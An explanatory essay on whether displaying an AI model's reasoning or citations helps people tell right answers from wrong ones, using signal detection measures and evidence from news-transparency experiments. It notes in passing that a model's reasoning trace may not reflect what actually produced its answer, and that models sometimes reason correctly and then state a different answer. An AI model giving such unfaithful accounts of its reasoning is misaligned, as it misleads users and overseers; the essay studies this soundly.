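# Does showing an AI's reasoning and sources earn warranted trust, or only more trust?

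## What makes trust warranted

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in fluent prose, and many now also show the steps that led to an answer or link to web pages that should support it. This is partly meant to help people judge whether to believe the answer. Computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and journalism scholars have all studied whether it does. Showing steps and links might help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, or it might make every answer look better, so that people accept more right and wrong answers alike.

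Take a small problem from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers from the company that makes Claude. What is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, meaning the largest whole number that divides both? A reader could meet the answer in three forms:

- on its own: the greatest common divisor is 21.
- with reasoning: 1071 is 2 × 462 with 147 left over, 462 is 3 × 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly 7 × 21, so the greatest common divisor is 21.
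- with a citation: the greatest common divisor is 21, followed by a link to (say) a textbook page on the Euclidean algorithm, which is the name for this method of dividing again and again by the remainder.

The answer is right. Suppose the model had instead swapped two digits in the second division and written a remainder of 12 instead of 21. With no further mistakes (147 is 12 × 12 with 3 left over, and 12 is exactly 4 × 3), it would arrive at 3. Because 3 does divide both 1071 and 462, the answer passes a quick check. This wrong answer has one more line of working than the right one, and the textbook link would look the same. If the working or the link makes a reader trust the 3 more, that added trust has nothing to do with whether the answer is correct.

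### Trust and trustworthiness

AI researchers mostly use "trust" to mean an attitude, the view that one can believe or depend on a source. Experimenters usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is what the person then does with an answer, such as accepting, acting on or overriding it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, gives the example of a physician who relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions.

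What people say about trust often differs from how they act. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), which collects excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill noticed that people say they do not trust hospital consultants and then get cross when their operations are delayed. She cautioned that when people have no alternative, their behaviour is poor evidence of whether they trust.

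Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the model. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) defines it relative to a "contract", meaning any specific expectation a user might have of a model, such as that its answers are correct or that it does not discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. People can trust a model that lacks this capability or distrust one that has it.

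Trust is warranted, on their account, when trustworthiness causes it. They propose a test with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change how good the model really is, by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with something that is always right.
3. Measure trust again.

Trust in a source is warranted to the extent that it depends on the source's actual reliability and would fall if that reliability fell.

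Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a polished user interface. Polish and accuracy tend to go together, since a developer with a large budget can pay for both. But if a user trusts the model because of its polish, making its predictions worse won't change that trust. They also cite an earlier study of a clinical tool whose interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy. They accept that, under their definition, even trust in an excellent model can be unwarranted. A person who trusts a good system for its looks will not come to harm today, but would trust it just as much after a bad update. The definition also allows for warranted *distrust*, which they count as a good outcome when a model can't do what the user wants.

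Philosophers use "warranted" more broadly than this report does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust distinguishes well-grounded trust, which requires the trusted party to be trustworthy, from justified trust, which does not. For example, a patient who has good reason to believe a doctor is justified in trusting them, even if the doctor turns out to be a fraud. "Reliance" also has a narrower use in philosophy, which Jacovi and colleagues follow, where it applies only to objects without intentions, such as a stool that bears someone's weight. This report uses "reliance" for what people do with an AI's answer, because most experiments with AI need a word for that behaviour.

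In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill called more trust a stupid aim, since trust can be unwarranted. She gave the example of people who trusted too much when they gave their savings to Bernard Madoff, the financier who stole them. She would aim instead for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, and she thinks people already make such distinctions in ordinary life. For example, she might trust a particular teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

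O'Neill also doubted that openness alone would produce well-placed trust. In the Reith excerpts, she observed that public trust seemed to have receded while institutions published more about themselves. She argued that people need both information and the means to judge it, and that a flood of material nobody can check provides only the first. In her view, well-placed trust comes from active inquiry: tracing a claim to its source, asking questions, and seeing over time whether what the source says turns out to be true. Reading more copies of the same newspaper or citing a favourite website, she argued, is no substitute for this inquiry.

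O'Neill concedes that such inquiry asks a lot of people. A patient who cannot assess an operation must rely on the surgeon's explanation, which already requires trusting the surgeon. How much inquiry an AI's user can manage depends partly on what the system shows them.

### What the displays are

A language model generates text a piece at a time, and each new piece depends on all the text before it. A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is text that the model generates before its final answer, so it can affect that answer. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop the ones that fail. A trace may not report what really produced the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it does.

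Users of commercial systems seldom see the raw trace. They see either a *reasoning summary*, which is a shortened or rewritten version, or nothing. Anthropic's developer interface has no setting that returns the raw trace. A different model writes the summary, the model that did the reasoning never receives it, and Anthropic's newer models omit it by default. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, under which developers cannot get the raw reasoning and must ask for a summary if they want one. Withholding the raw trace goes back at least to OpenAI's o1 in 2024, when ChatGPT showed details of o1's reasoning but not the raw text. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called this a big step backwards. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights, however, can read the whole trace.

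A summary can also contain no evidence. OpenAI's guide includes one for a question about the capital of France. It describes Paris as a well-known fact, then covers whether to add a hint of the city's charm, and ends with the decision to give a short, direct reply. This gives a reader who doesn't already know the answer nothing to check.

An *after-the-fact explanation* is produced after the answer is fixed, so it cannot have helped produce that answer. When a user asks why, the model generates a justification from the question and its own answer. A model that had answered 3 to the divisor problem could generate a justification for 3. Older systems sorted loan applications or medical images and generated no prose, so a separate program often explained their decisions, for example by highlighting the parts of an application that most affected the decision.

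A *citation* links a sentence in an answer to an outside document. Systems commonly run a search, add the pages they find to the model's input, and have the model generate an answer with markers that point to those pages. Some systems instead generate the answer first and then look for matching pages. A model with no search tool can also generate a reference from patterns in its training data, but the work it refers to may not exist. In each case, a reader can ask whether the cited page supports the sentence, meaning whether the page states what the sentence says.

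### Two ways to be convinced by an argument

All of these displays offer the reader something like an argument, and philosophers were thinking about how arguments persuade non-experts well before chatbots. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman took up a problem he traces to Plato, which is how someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In his version, a novice listens to two experts who disagree and has no time or ability to become an expert.

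Goldman distinguishes two ways in which experts' arguments might help a novice. In *direct* justification, the novice gains good grounds for the premises and for the step from premises to conclusion, and so for the conclusion itself. In *indirect* justification, the novice lacks those grounds. He judges from how well an expert argues that the expert probably knows the subject, and infers that the conclusion is probably true.

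Anyone who can multiply can take the direct route with the divisor problem. Three times 147 is 441, and 462 minus 441 is 21, so a remainder of 12 must be wrong. But people don't usually consult an AI about things they could easily work out themselves. If the question is whether two medicines interact badly, or whether a court would enforce a clause in a lease, most readers are Goldman's novices. They usually lack some of the expert's premises, they are badly placed to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, and they don't know the objections a specialist would raise. Goldman calls statements *esoteric* when the novice is unable to tell in this way whether they are true, and he presumes that such statements make up a large part of any expert's argument.

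Goldman still sees some value in the indirect route. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never manages a rebuttal, the novice has some evidence that the first knows more, even without being able to tell whether the rebuttals are sound. Goldman is much more wary of quickness and smoothness, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

Goldman's better sign of competence depends on a rival who is trying to win, and a person reading a single chatbot's answer has no such rival. A reasoning trace may include objections and replies, but the same model generated both. The novice is left to judge mostly by style, meaning orderly steps, an assured tone and the presence of links. These are close to the signs Goldman trusted least, and a language model produces them easily whether or not its answer is right.

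Citations seem to let a novice rely on someone else's authority. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a doctor who cites studies. They say the patient need not understand the studies, so long as the studies are respectable and their claims match the doctor's. That seems right, but the second condition is harder to check. A reader can often recognise a respectable journal from the link, but has to open the study to find out whether its claims match.

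Goldman suggests that a novice's best evidence for trusting an expert may be the expert's track record. A novice can't check a prediction today that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it was right. A forecaster who keeps being right about such things must know something. People can judge AI systems this way too, and they use benchmarks to do it on a large scale. But a track record applies to the system as a whole. If a model is right nine times in ten, its record doesn't help a user tell which answer is wrong.

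### Three conditions for a display

Showing an AI's reasoning or sources could hint at when to trust it. Jacovi and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that chooses between two options and is right only half the time. If an explanation reveals that the model does better on some kinds of case than on others, its user has some idea of when to believe it, even though the model has not improved.

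Reasoning or citations earn warranted trust only if they differ between right and wrong answers, and the reader looks at them and can see the difference. The review *Trust in AI* (2024) gives nearly the same conditions: a cue leads to an accurate judgement of a system only if it is relevant to how well the system performs, available to the user, noticed, and correctly interpreted.

A display can be true and informative without helping to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, so this requirement is easy to overlook. The textbook page on the Euclidean algorithm is accurate, but it could accompany an answer of 3 as easily as an answer of 21. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) similarly requires that a cue reflect the qualities that make the model trustworthy. O'Neill's talk gives an example of a cue that does, a shop that takes back the socks she buys there with no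 questions asked. A shop with bad socks could hardly afford that promise, whereas a model faces no comparable loss for setting out a wrong answer neatly.

Whether readers can see the difference depends on what they know and on which parts of the reasoning are displayed. In the divisor problem, anyone who redoes the second line will see the mistake. If the display only summarized the method as repeated division, even a mathematician would have to redo the whole problem to catch it.

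Displayed reasoning exposes a wrong answer only if it contains a visible flaw, the reader knows enough to spot the flaw, and the reader looks. Looking takes time that many people came to the AI to save. Because all three conditions must hold at once, modest shortfalls multiply. In a hypothetical set of 100 wrong answers, 80 come with a visible flaw in the reasoning. The reader knows enough to spot half of those flaws but reads the reasoning only a quarter of the time, so the display exposes 10 of the 100 wrong answers. But its presence can influence the reader on all 100, and on every right answer too, because people can notice a block of reasoning or a link without reading or opening it.

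## How to tell better-placed trust from more trust

Suppose people rate their trust in an AI at 3.6 out of 5 when they see only its answers, and at 3.8 when they also see its reasoning. They may have become better at recognising its right answers, or they may now believe all its answers a little more. The ratings are consistent with both explanations because they don't measure which answers people believed.

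In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people can report high trust in a system that agrees with them, whether or not they can tell its good advice from its bad. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) found that summaries of a model's reasoning raised people's trust but not their scores on logic problems.

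Ratings also depend on how people use the scale. The psychologist Philip Higham began his career in Canada, where the average undergraduate essay got about 70%, and then moved to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. He re-marked his first batch of British essays to average about 62%, although he thought no worse of them. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, use this story to warn that an average rating reflects both what people think and the cutoffs they set between ratings. Showing an AI's reasoning could also shift those cutoffs.

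### Two acceptance rates

To tell the two stories apart, an experimenter has to record whether each answer was right and whether the person accepted it. This gives two rates:

- H, the share of right answers that people accept
- F, the share of wrong answers that people accept

The letters stand for "hits" and "false alarms", terms from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI in this way, with correct advice as the signal.

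An experiment needs to measure how often people accept correct AI answers as well as how often they accept wrong ones. Higham and his co-authors criticise a test of short videos that taught people to spot manipulative techniques, because the test contained only manipulative statements. Viewers who had started to see manipulation everywhere would have scored well. An experiment that shows people only wrong AI answers has the same weakness, since a display that made people reject every answer would look like a success.

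In an invented example, people accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones without a display. Display A raises these rates to 75% and 65%, so people accept more of both, but the gap between the rates stays at 10 points. Display B instead changes them to 68% and 40%, which widens the gap to 28 points.

### Discrimination and bias

The gap is only a rough measure of how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Accepting 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones takes much less skill than accepting 99% and 89%, though both gaps are 10 points. Signal detection theory accounts for this by assuming that each answer seems more or less plausible to the reader, who accepts it if its plausibility passes a threshold. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but some wrong answers seem more plausible than some right ones.

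The simplest version of the theory assumes that plausibility follows a bell curve for each group, with the same spread. Put the average wrong answer at 0, the average right answer at d′ and the threshold at k, all in standard deviations. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve: z(50%) is 0, because half the curve lies below its average, and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

1. F is the part of the wrong-answer curve above k, so z(F) = −k.
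2. The right-answer curve has the same shape but sits d′ higher, so z(H) = d′ − k.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes k and leaves **d′ = z(H) − z(F)**.
4. A neutral threshold would lie halfway between the two averages, at d′/2. The real threshold differs from it by c = k − d′/2, which works out as **c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]**.

Discrimination (d′) is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Acceptance bias (c) is negative for someone who leans towards accepting answers and positive for someone who leans towards rejecting them.

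| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Display A | 75% | 65% | 0.29 | −0.53 |
| Display B | 68% | 40% | 0.72 | −0.11 |

Display A mostly lowers the threshold. If Display A had raised acceptance of wrong answers to about 66% instead of 65%, d′ would not have changed. Display B barely moves the threshold relative to the midpoint and nearly triples d′.

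If a participant accepts all 20 of the right answers, z(H) is infinite, so d′ can't be calculated directly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common fix: it adds half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of chances. That turns 20 out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21, or about 98%. The equal-spread assumption can also be wrong, and you can't check it with a single pair of rates.

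### Ratings answer by answer

Ratings become useful again if people rate each answer separately and the experimenter sorts the ratings by whether the answer was right. The experimenter can then subtract the average rating of wrong answers from the average rating of right ones, but this difference also depends on how people use the scale.

Higham and his co-authors show that the difference between average ratings for true and false news can vary even when people are equally good at telling them apart. They imagine three groups who rate headlines from 1 to 7, all with the same discrimination, a d′ of 1. The first group spreads its ratings across the scale, and its average ratings for true and false headlines differ by 0.997. The second is more reluctant to give high ratings, and the difference is 1.184. The third gives mostly 1s and 7s, which raises the difference to 2.180. An experimenter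 comparing these differences would wrongly conclude that the third group was twice as good as the first at spotting false news.

Their remedy is the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, which keeps the order of the ratings and ignores the numbers. For the group that spread its ratings out, the steps are:

1. Count only a 7 as acceptance. The group then accepts 2.3% of true headlines and 0.1% of false ones.
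2. Count a 6 or 7 as acceptance. The rates become 15.9% and 2.3%.
3. Count a 5 or higher, which gives 50% and 15.9%, and continue down the scale until everything counts.
4. Plot each pair as a point, with F across and H up, and join the points.

The *area under the curve*, or AUC, measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. AUC varied by only 0.019 across the three imaginary groups. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, the AUCs in the invented example are 0.57 with no display, 0.58 with display A and 0.69 with display B.

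AUC doesn't measure calibration, which is whether people's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who is 99% sure of every right answer and 98% sure of every wrong one has a perfect AUC but terrible calibration. The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong.

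Fernandes and colleagues note that a person who always reports 50% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.25. A person can get a lower, and so better, score without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If an AI is right 95% of the time, someone who reports 95% confidence in every answer without reading it scores about 0.05. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare across experiments in which the AI's accuracy differs.

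Experimenters can ask people how confident they are in the AI's answer or in their own final answer. Fernandes and colleagues based their AUC and Brier scores on confidence in the final answer, so those scores measure whether people knew when they themselves were right.

### When people answer first

If a person accepts a right answer, they may have recognised it as right, or they may have held the same view already. In the most common design in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answer alone, then see the AI's answer, then decide whether to change their minds. Schemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, proposed two measures for this design:

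- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR): of the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR): of the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

An ideal user would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. For disagreements only, RAIR corresponds to H and 1 − RSR to F. In ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people who initially disagreed with the advice switched to it 34% of the time when it was right and resisted it 80% of the time when it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so these people leaned strongly towards their own first answers.

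If a person starts with a wrong answer, sees the AI give the same wrong answer and keeps it, the older scoring method counts this as overreliance. Schemmer's measures exclude this case because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice when it matched their first answer.

This design suits a doctor who has already looked at a scan better than it suits someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject, who may have no first answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that people may cling to a first answer because they have committed to it. These researchers prefer to study people who see the AI's answer from the start, as most chatbot users do. Overall H and F can be measured in that setting, but they don't distinguish people the AI persuaded from people who already agreed with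 it. A comparison group that sees the same answers without the display helps, because prior agreement should be about equal in both groups.

### How the AI's accuracy changes the verdict

H and F don't include how often the AI is right, which greatly affects whether a display does more good than harm. The table applies the invented rates to 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time and 1,000 from one that is right half the time. A correct decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

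| AI accuracy | Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 570 | 25 | 595 |
| 95% | A | 712.5 | 32.5 | 730 |
| 95% | B | 646 | 20 | 676 |
| 50% | None | 300 | 250 | 550 |
| 50% | A | 375 | 325 | 550 |
| 50% | B | 340 | 200 | 640 |

At 95% accuracy, display A adds about 142 accepted right answers and 7.5 accepted wrong ones. Its net effect is good unless accepting a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, each compared with rejecting the answer. The ratio of harm to benefit is well below 19 for a film recommendation but could be far above it for a question about whether two medicines interact. At 50% accuracy, A adds 75 of each, so the break-even ratio falls to 1.

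For any display that raises both rates, where p is the AI's accuracy:

break-even ratio = (p × rise in H) ÷ ((1 − p) × rise in F)

Display B has no break-even ratio against showing nothing, because it raises acceptance of right answers and lowers acceptance of wrong ones. At 95% accuracy, though, A leads people to accept 66.5 more right answers than B does and 12.5 more wrong ones, so A is better than B if the harm of accepting a wrong answer is less than about 5 times the benefit of accepting a right one.

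A display that only makes people more accepting can help them if the AI is very accurate and they are too suspicious of it. But the added trust is still not warranted. If an update cut the AI's accuracy from 95% to 50%, readers of display A would still accept 15 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong answers, and they would no longer benefit.

The last column of the table shows the problem with judging a display by the share of final decisions that are correct, a measure used in 16 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review. When the AI is 95% accurate, display A scores best, although its readers are hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that when people can't tell them apart at all, each extra percentage point of acceptance raises the share of correct decisions by 2p − 1 points, where p is the AI's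 accuracy. That is 0.9 of a point at 95% accuracy and nothing at 50%.

Conversely, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy can conceal a shift in how much evidence people require. This happens in the table at 50%, where display A and no display both give 550 correct decisions. One way to avoid both problems is to report accuracy separately for the answers the AI got right and those it got wrong, as *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) does for AI help with fact-checking.

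A tendency to accept an AI's answers is not always a fault. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that in signal detection theory, the best threshold depends on the harms and benefits of each outcome. It also depends on how common right answers are. If an AI is right 95% of the time, the odds that an answer is right are 19 to 1 before the user reads anything. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the user should reject an answer only when what they see is more than 19 times as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one, and few displays contain evidence that strong.

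A person can accept a wrong answer from an AI and still have made the best decision available, so overreliance, meaning acceptance of an answer that turns out to be wrong, doesn't by itself show that anyone was careless. For similar reasons, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis. They propose separating how often people follow the AI from how well they can tell one case from another.

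### Accuracy in experiments and in use

Many experiments fix the AI's accuracy at 50%. Fernandes and colleagues chose ten problems, five of which the AI solved. Schemmer and colleagues used eight right and eight wrong answers from an AI whose real accuracy was 86%. Other experiments use more realistic rates, such as the 71% and 64% in *Adjust for Trust* (2025).

Current models are right much more than half the time on many kinds of question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time, and the lowest-scoring model 68.7%. The break-even ratio for display A would be about 2 at the weakest model's accuracy and about 44 at the strongest model's.

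These figures don't carry over exactly to everyday use. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, which makes them harder for AI than most easy questions. They also left out questions that need expert knowledge, which is often what people want from an AI. Repeated use also makes at least one error more likely. When a model had to be right on all 16 attempts at a set of four closely related questions, the top five models averaged 85.8%.

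Experimenters still have a good reason to use 50% accuracy. A participant who judges 20 answers from an AI with 95% accuracy will see one wrong answer on average, far too few to estimate F. At 50%, experimenters can measure both rates with plenty of wrong answers and then recalculate the totals for a realistic accuracy, as in the table above.

This recalculation assumes that people behave the same way when errors are rare, which may not be true. Schoeffer and colleagues describe earlier research in which people quickly came to rely too much on highly reliable automation and too little on less reliable automation. If the same applies to chatbots, an experiment full of errors will make people look more vigilant than they are in everyday use.

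### Three things an experiment can vary

An AI can give a right answer after unsound reasoning, or a wrong answer after sound reasoning. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases in which models failed to carry out simple text procedures correctly. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. A citation can fail independently of both the answer and the reasoning. For the divisor problem, an experimenter could show 21 or 3 as the answer, with correct or faulty working, and with a link to a page that does or doesn't explain the method.

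An experiment must include both right and wrong answers to measure how often people accept each (H for right answers, F for wrong ones). If both groups judge both kinds of answer but only one group sees the display, the experiment can show whether the display helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. It can't show which part of the display helped, because wrong answers may have worse reasoning but may also be longer or come from harder questions.

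The results also depend on the answer key. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured overreliance at 15.6% across 50 medical images. Participants' decisions stayed the same, but the rate fell to 11.4% after the researchers dropped 23 ambiguous images, and to 7.8% once they corrected the key against an independent radiologist's readings.

An experimenter can keep the answer fixed and vary whether the reasoning is sound. If readers accept the answer equally often after sound and unsound steps, they either aren't checking the steps or can't spot the errors. If they accept it less often after unsound steps, at least some of them are responding to the content.

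This still doesn't show that seeing the reasoning helps people in practice. A careful reader might notice a remainder of 12 where there should be 21, and so reject a final answer of 21 that is correct. Noticing flaws improves decisions only if the reasoning shown with wrong answers has more flaws than the reasoning shown with right ones, and testing readers can't establish that. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to notice than a model's own. Even sound steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

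An experiment can vary a citation's validity by keeping the sentence the same and changing whether the linked page supports it. If a link to an irrelevant page raises acceptance as much as a link to a supporting page, people are responding to the presence of a link. An experiment that only compares sentences with and without links can't detect this, because it doesn't include links to pages that fail to support the sentence.

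Someone who could spot every bad citation could still misjudge answers, because a page that supports a sentence can itself be mistaken, and a model can cite the wrong page for a true sentence. To test whether checking citations improves people's decisions, an experimenter has to vary whether the answers are true as well as whether the citations support them, and include each combination roughly as often as real systems produce it.

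## News stories that show their process and sources

Newsrooms began showing readers their methods long before AI companies did, and they too hoped to gain trust. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, added "Be Accountable and Transparent" to its code of ethics in 2014, in the code's first revision in 18 years. According to News Literacy Matters' *How does transparency make a story more reliable* (2019), the society's Anna Gutierrez argued for the change on the grounds that openness can rebuild trust with an increasingly sceptical public.

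Latvala (2023) sets out the hypothesis that audiences will trust publications more if the publications explain how and why they made a story, disclose more of the background and introduce its writers. Latvala, a journalist, examined the idea during a fellowship at Oxford University's Reuters Institute.

Most experiments on this hypothesis take a sound story, add a box or other feature showing its process or sources, and ask people how credible they find it. That can show whether openness raises trust, but not whether the extra trust goes to stories that deserve it. A few experiments come closer to testing this because they include false or badly reported stories.

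### What newsrooms show

The simplest form is a short box on the page about how the newsroom made the story. Trusting News trains journalists to earn trust, and it promotes these boxes. In *“Explain your process” box improves perceptions of news organization*, it suggests explaining why the newsroom chose the story, how long the reporting took, how many people the reporters interviewed, how they checked the facts and which public records they used.

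The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet adds "ethics boxes" to some crime stories. Swedish papers differ on whether to name suspects. In the Reuters Institute's *These newsrooms are trying to boost trust through transparency. Is it working?*, Aftonbladet's deputy publisher, Martin Schori, says readers ask about such decisions every day. Another box explains how the paper handles anonymous sources.

Some newsrooms publish much more. The Markup, an American investigative outlet, publishes its data, methods and statistical techniques in a section called Show Your Work. The documentary series Frontline put its interviews about Russian hacking online. According to Nieman Reports' *Can “Extreme Transparency” Fight Fake News and Create More Trust With Readers?*, visitors spent an average of 28 minutes with them, twice the average for Frontline's site.

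A reader can check a quotation against the full interview, or rerun an analysis on the published data, but has nothing to check a box against if it only says that the reporters spoke to 12 people. *Watching the Watchdogs* (Keith Norambuena, Reis Farina and colleagues, 2023) cites a related worry from the journalism researcher Michael Karlsson that the explanation comes from the same newsroom as the story. A reader who distrusts the story therefore has little reason to believe the box.

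In the Reuters Institute's surveys in Brazil, India, Britain and the United States, large majorities responded positively when asked whether practices such as explaining editorial decisions would increase trust. Experiments with real news pages have had much less encouraging results.

### Whether a process box raises credibility

The Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas tested process boxes in three experiments. In the first, 753 people read a story on a mock news site, with or without a box, and the box did not make the site more credible overall. Nieman Lab's *Want to build trust with readers?* reported that people who saw the box rated the site as more reliable. But reliability was one of 12 qualities on the questionnaire, and 12 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive. The chance is lower in this case because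 ratings of similar qualities tend to move together, but one gain in 12 is still weak evidence.

For the second experiment, the researchers made the box more prominent and recruited fewer than 600 people from the real audiences of USA TODAY and the Tennessean, a Nashville newspaper. This time, people who saw the box gave the outlets higher ratings on 11 of the 12 qualities, including accuracy, fairness and credibility. The exception was "does not have an agenda". The effect did not depend on people's politics or on how much they already trusted online news.

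The third experiment used a plainer, light grey card on stories from three newspapers owned by McClatchy. The card made no significant difference to how much the 321 participants trusted the article, the reporter or the newspaper. The test statistics in the Center for Media Engagement's *Behind the Story Cards* imply that the card's presence and position explained at most about 0.6% of the variation in any of these trust ratings.

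A box may need to be prominent to have any effect, but the newspapers, stories and audiences also changed between experiments, so prominence is not the only possible explanation.

Other researchers have had similarly mixed results. Curry and Stroud (2021), in *The effects of journalistic transparency on credibility assessments and engagement intentions*, tested a package of features, including details about the author and why and how the journalist wrote the story. The package raised both how credible people found the news and their intention to engage with it, across three topics and regardless of participants' politics.

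By contrast, a 2014 Swedish experiment by Karlsson, Christer Clerwall and Lars Nord found that transparency had almost no effect on credibility, although Keith Norambuena and colleagues report that it found a positive effect when journalists explained their own stance on the issue. In *The more, the better?* (2021), Henke, Holtrup and Möhring ran two experiments with 2,262 people in total, more than the three Texas experiments combined. They found no effect on the credibility of the article or its source. People's scepticism towards the media and their involvement with the subject predicted credibility better. The first of two experiments in Koliska's *Trust and Journalistic Transparency Online* (2022) also suggested that transparency in its current form may not raise trust. In *Readers value objectivity over transparency* (2017), an experiment with 222 people, participants rated the articles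 without transparency features as more credible.

Overall, a typical process box probably does little for trust, though a prominent one can sometimes raise it. Trusting News made a more confident claim to journalists in *See two ways journalists showed their process with Kirk coverage*, a newsletter about reporting on the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. It said research shows that this kind of openness helps boost trust.

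### How many readers notice

Many people don't notice the box. In the McClatchy experiment, 33.7% of people remembered the card when it was within the story's text and 21.2% when it was at the bottom, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nieman Lab's *Maybe greater transparency can increase trust in news* (2020) compared overlooking the card to ignoring banner advertisements.

Even these figures are probably too high, because 8.4% of the people whose page had no card also said they remembered one. If people who overlooked a real card were equally likely to make this mistake, only about 28% noticed the card in the text and about 14% noticed it at the bottom. If a card affects only the people who notice it, the average effect over all readers will be much smaller than the effect on those people. But comparing those who noticed it with those who didn't would be misleading, since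 people who read a page carefully may differ in other ways.

Readers may also look at a process box without remembering it. In one eye-tracking experiment, 90 people read two local news stories about suicide, with process boxes that varied in position, prominence and shape. Between 58% and 80% of them looked at the box, depending on the story and whether they read it first or second. High-contrast boxes drew attention, and so did text with no box around it. Reading the contents sometimes changed what people thought of the reporters' ethics, but it had no significant effect on the credibility of the news organization. This suggests that making the boxes more prominent won't be enough to raise credibility.

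In *The Search for Credibility*, Wojdynski and Varnum (2023) tracked the eyes of 79 adults reading investigative stories from outlets that belong to the Trust Project, a group that promotes visible signs of good journalism and funded the study. On each page, people looked at information about the journalist for an average of 6.1 seconds, which is long enough to notice a biography but hardly long enough to check it. They looked at links about the outlet's funding and standards for about 4 seconds.

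The researchers then told participants they would be asked about credibility and gave them three minutes to browse the site. People spent an average of 72 seconds on articles and 26 seconds on pages about the outlet's policies. The spread in time on the policy pages was nearly twice the average, so a few people probably read them at length while many skipped them.

Readers who looked longer at the links about standards rated the article as more credible. But the researchers didn't control who looked at what, and people who already liked an article may have been more willing to explore the links.

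In Curry and Stroud's experiment, credibility rose on average among the people who saw the transparency features, but Keith Norambuena and colleagues report that only 32 of those 613 people, about 5%, interacted with them. Others may have read a biography or a label without clicking on anything, but close inspection by one reader in 20 probably doesn't account for the whole gain. More likely, many people took the presence of the features as a good sign in itself. Sisi Wei, editor-in-chief of The Markup, says many of her own readers gain trust from knowing that the material is there.

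### When the story is false

The experiment with USA TODAY and the Tennessean doesn't show whether the same box would also make a bad story more credible. It used two stories that the newspapers had already published, according to Editor & Publisher. Readers who thought better of these outlets may well have been right, but a box on a careless story might have impressed them just as much. Few experiments compare sound and unsound stories, and most of those test the name of a source or a link rather than an account of the reporting.

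In one experiment that did use false stories, Munger and others showed people in Colombia and Mexico mock WhatsApp messages containing the stories, some with a link to the outlet that had published them (described in Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025, *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*). The link made people believe the story more and made them more willing to read and share it. The experiment included no true stories, so it doesn't show whether a link would raise belief in those by more.

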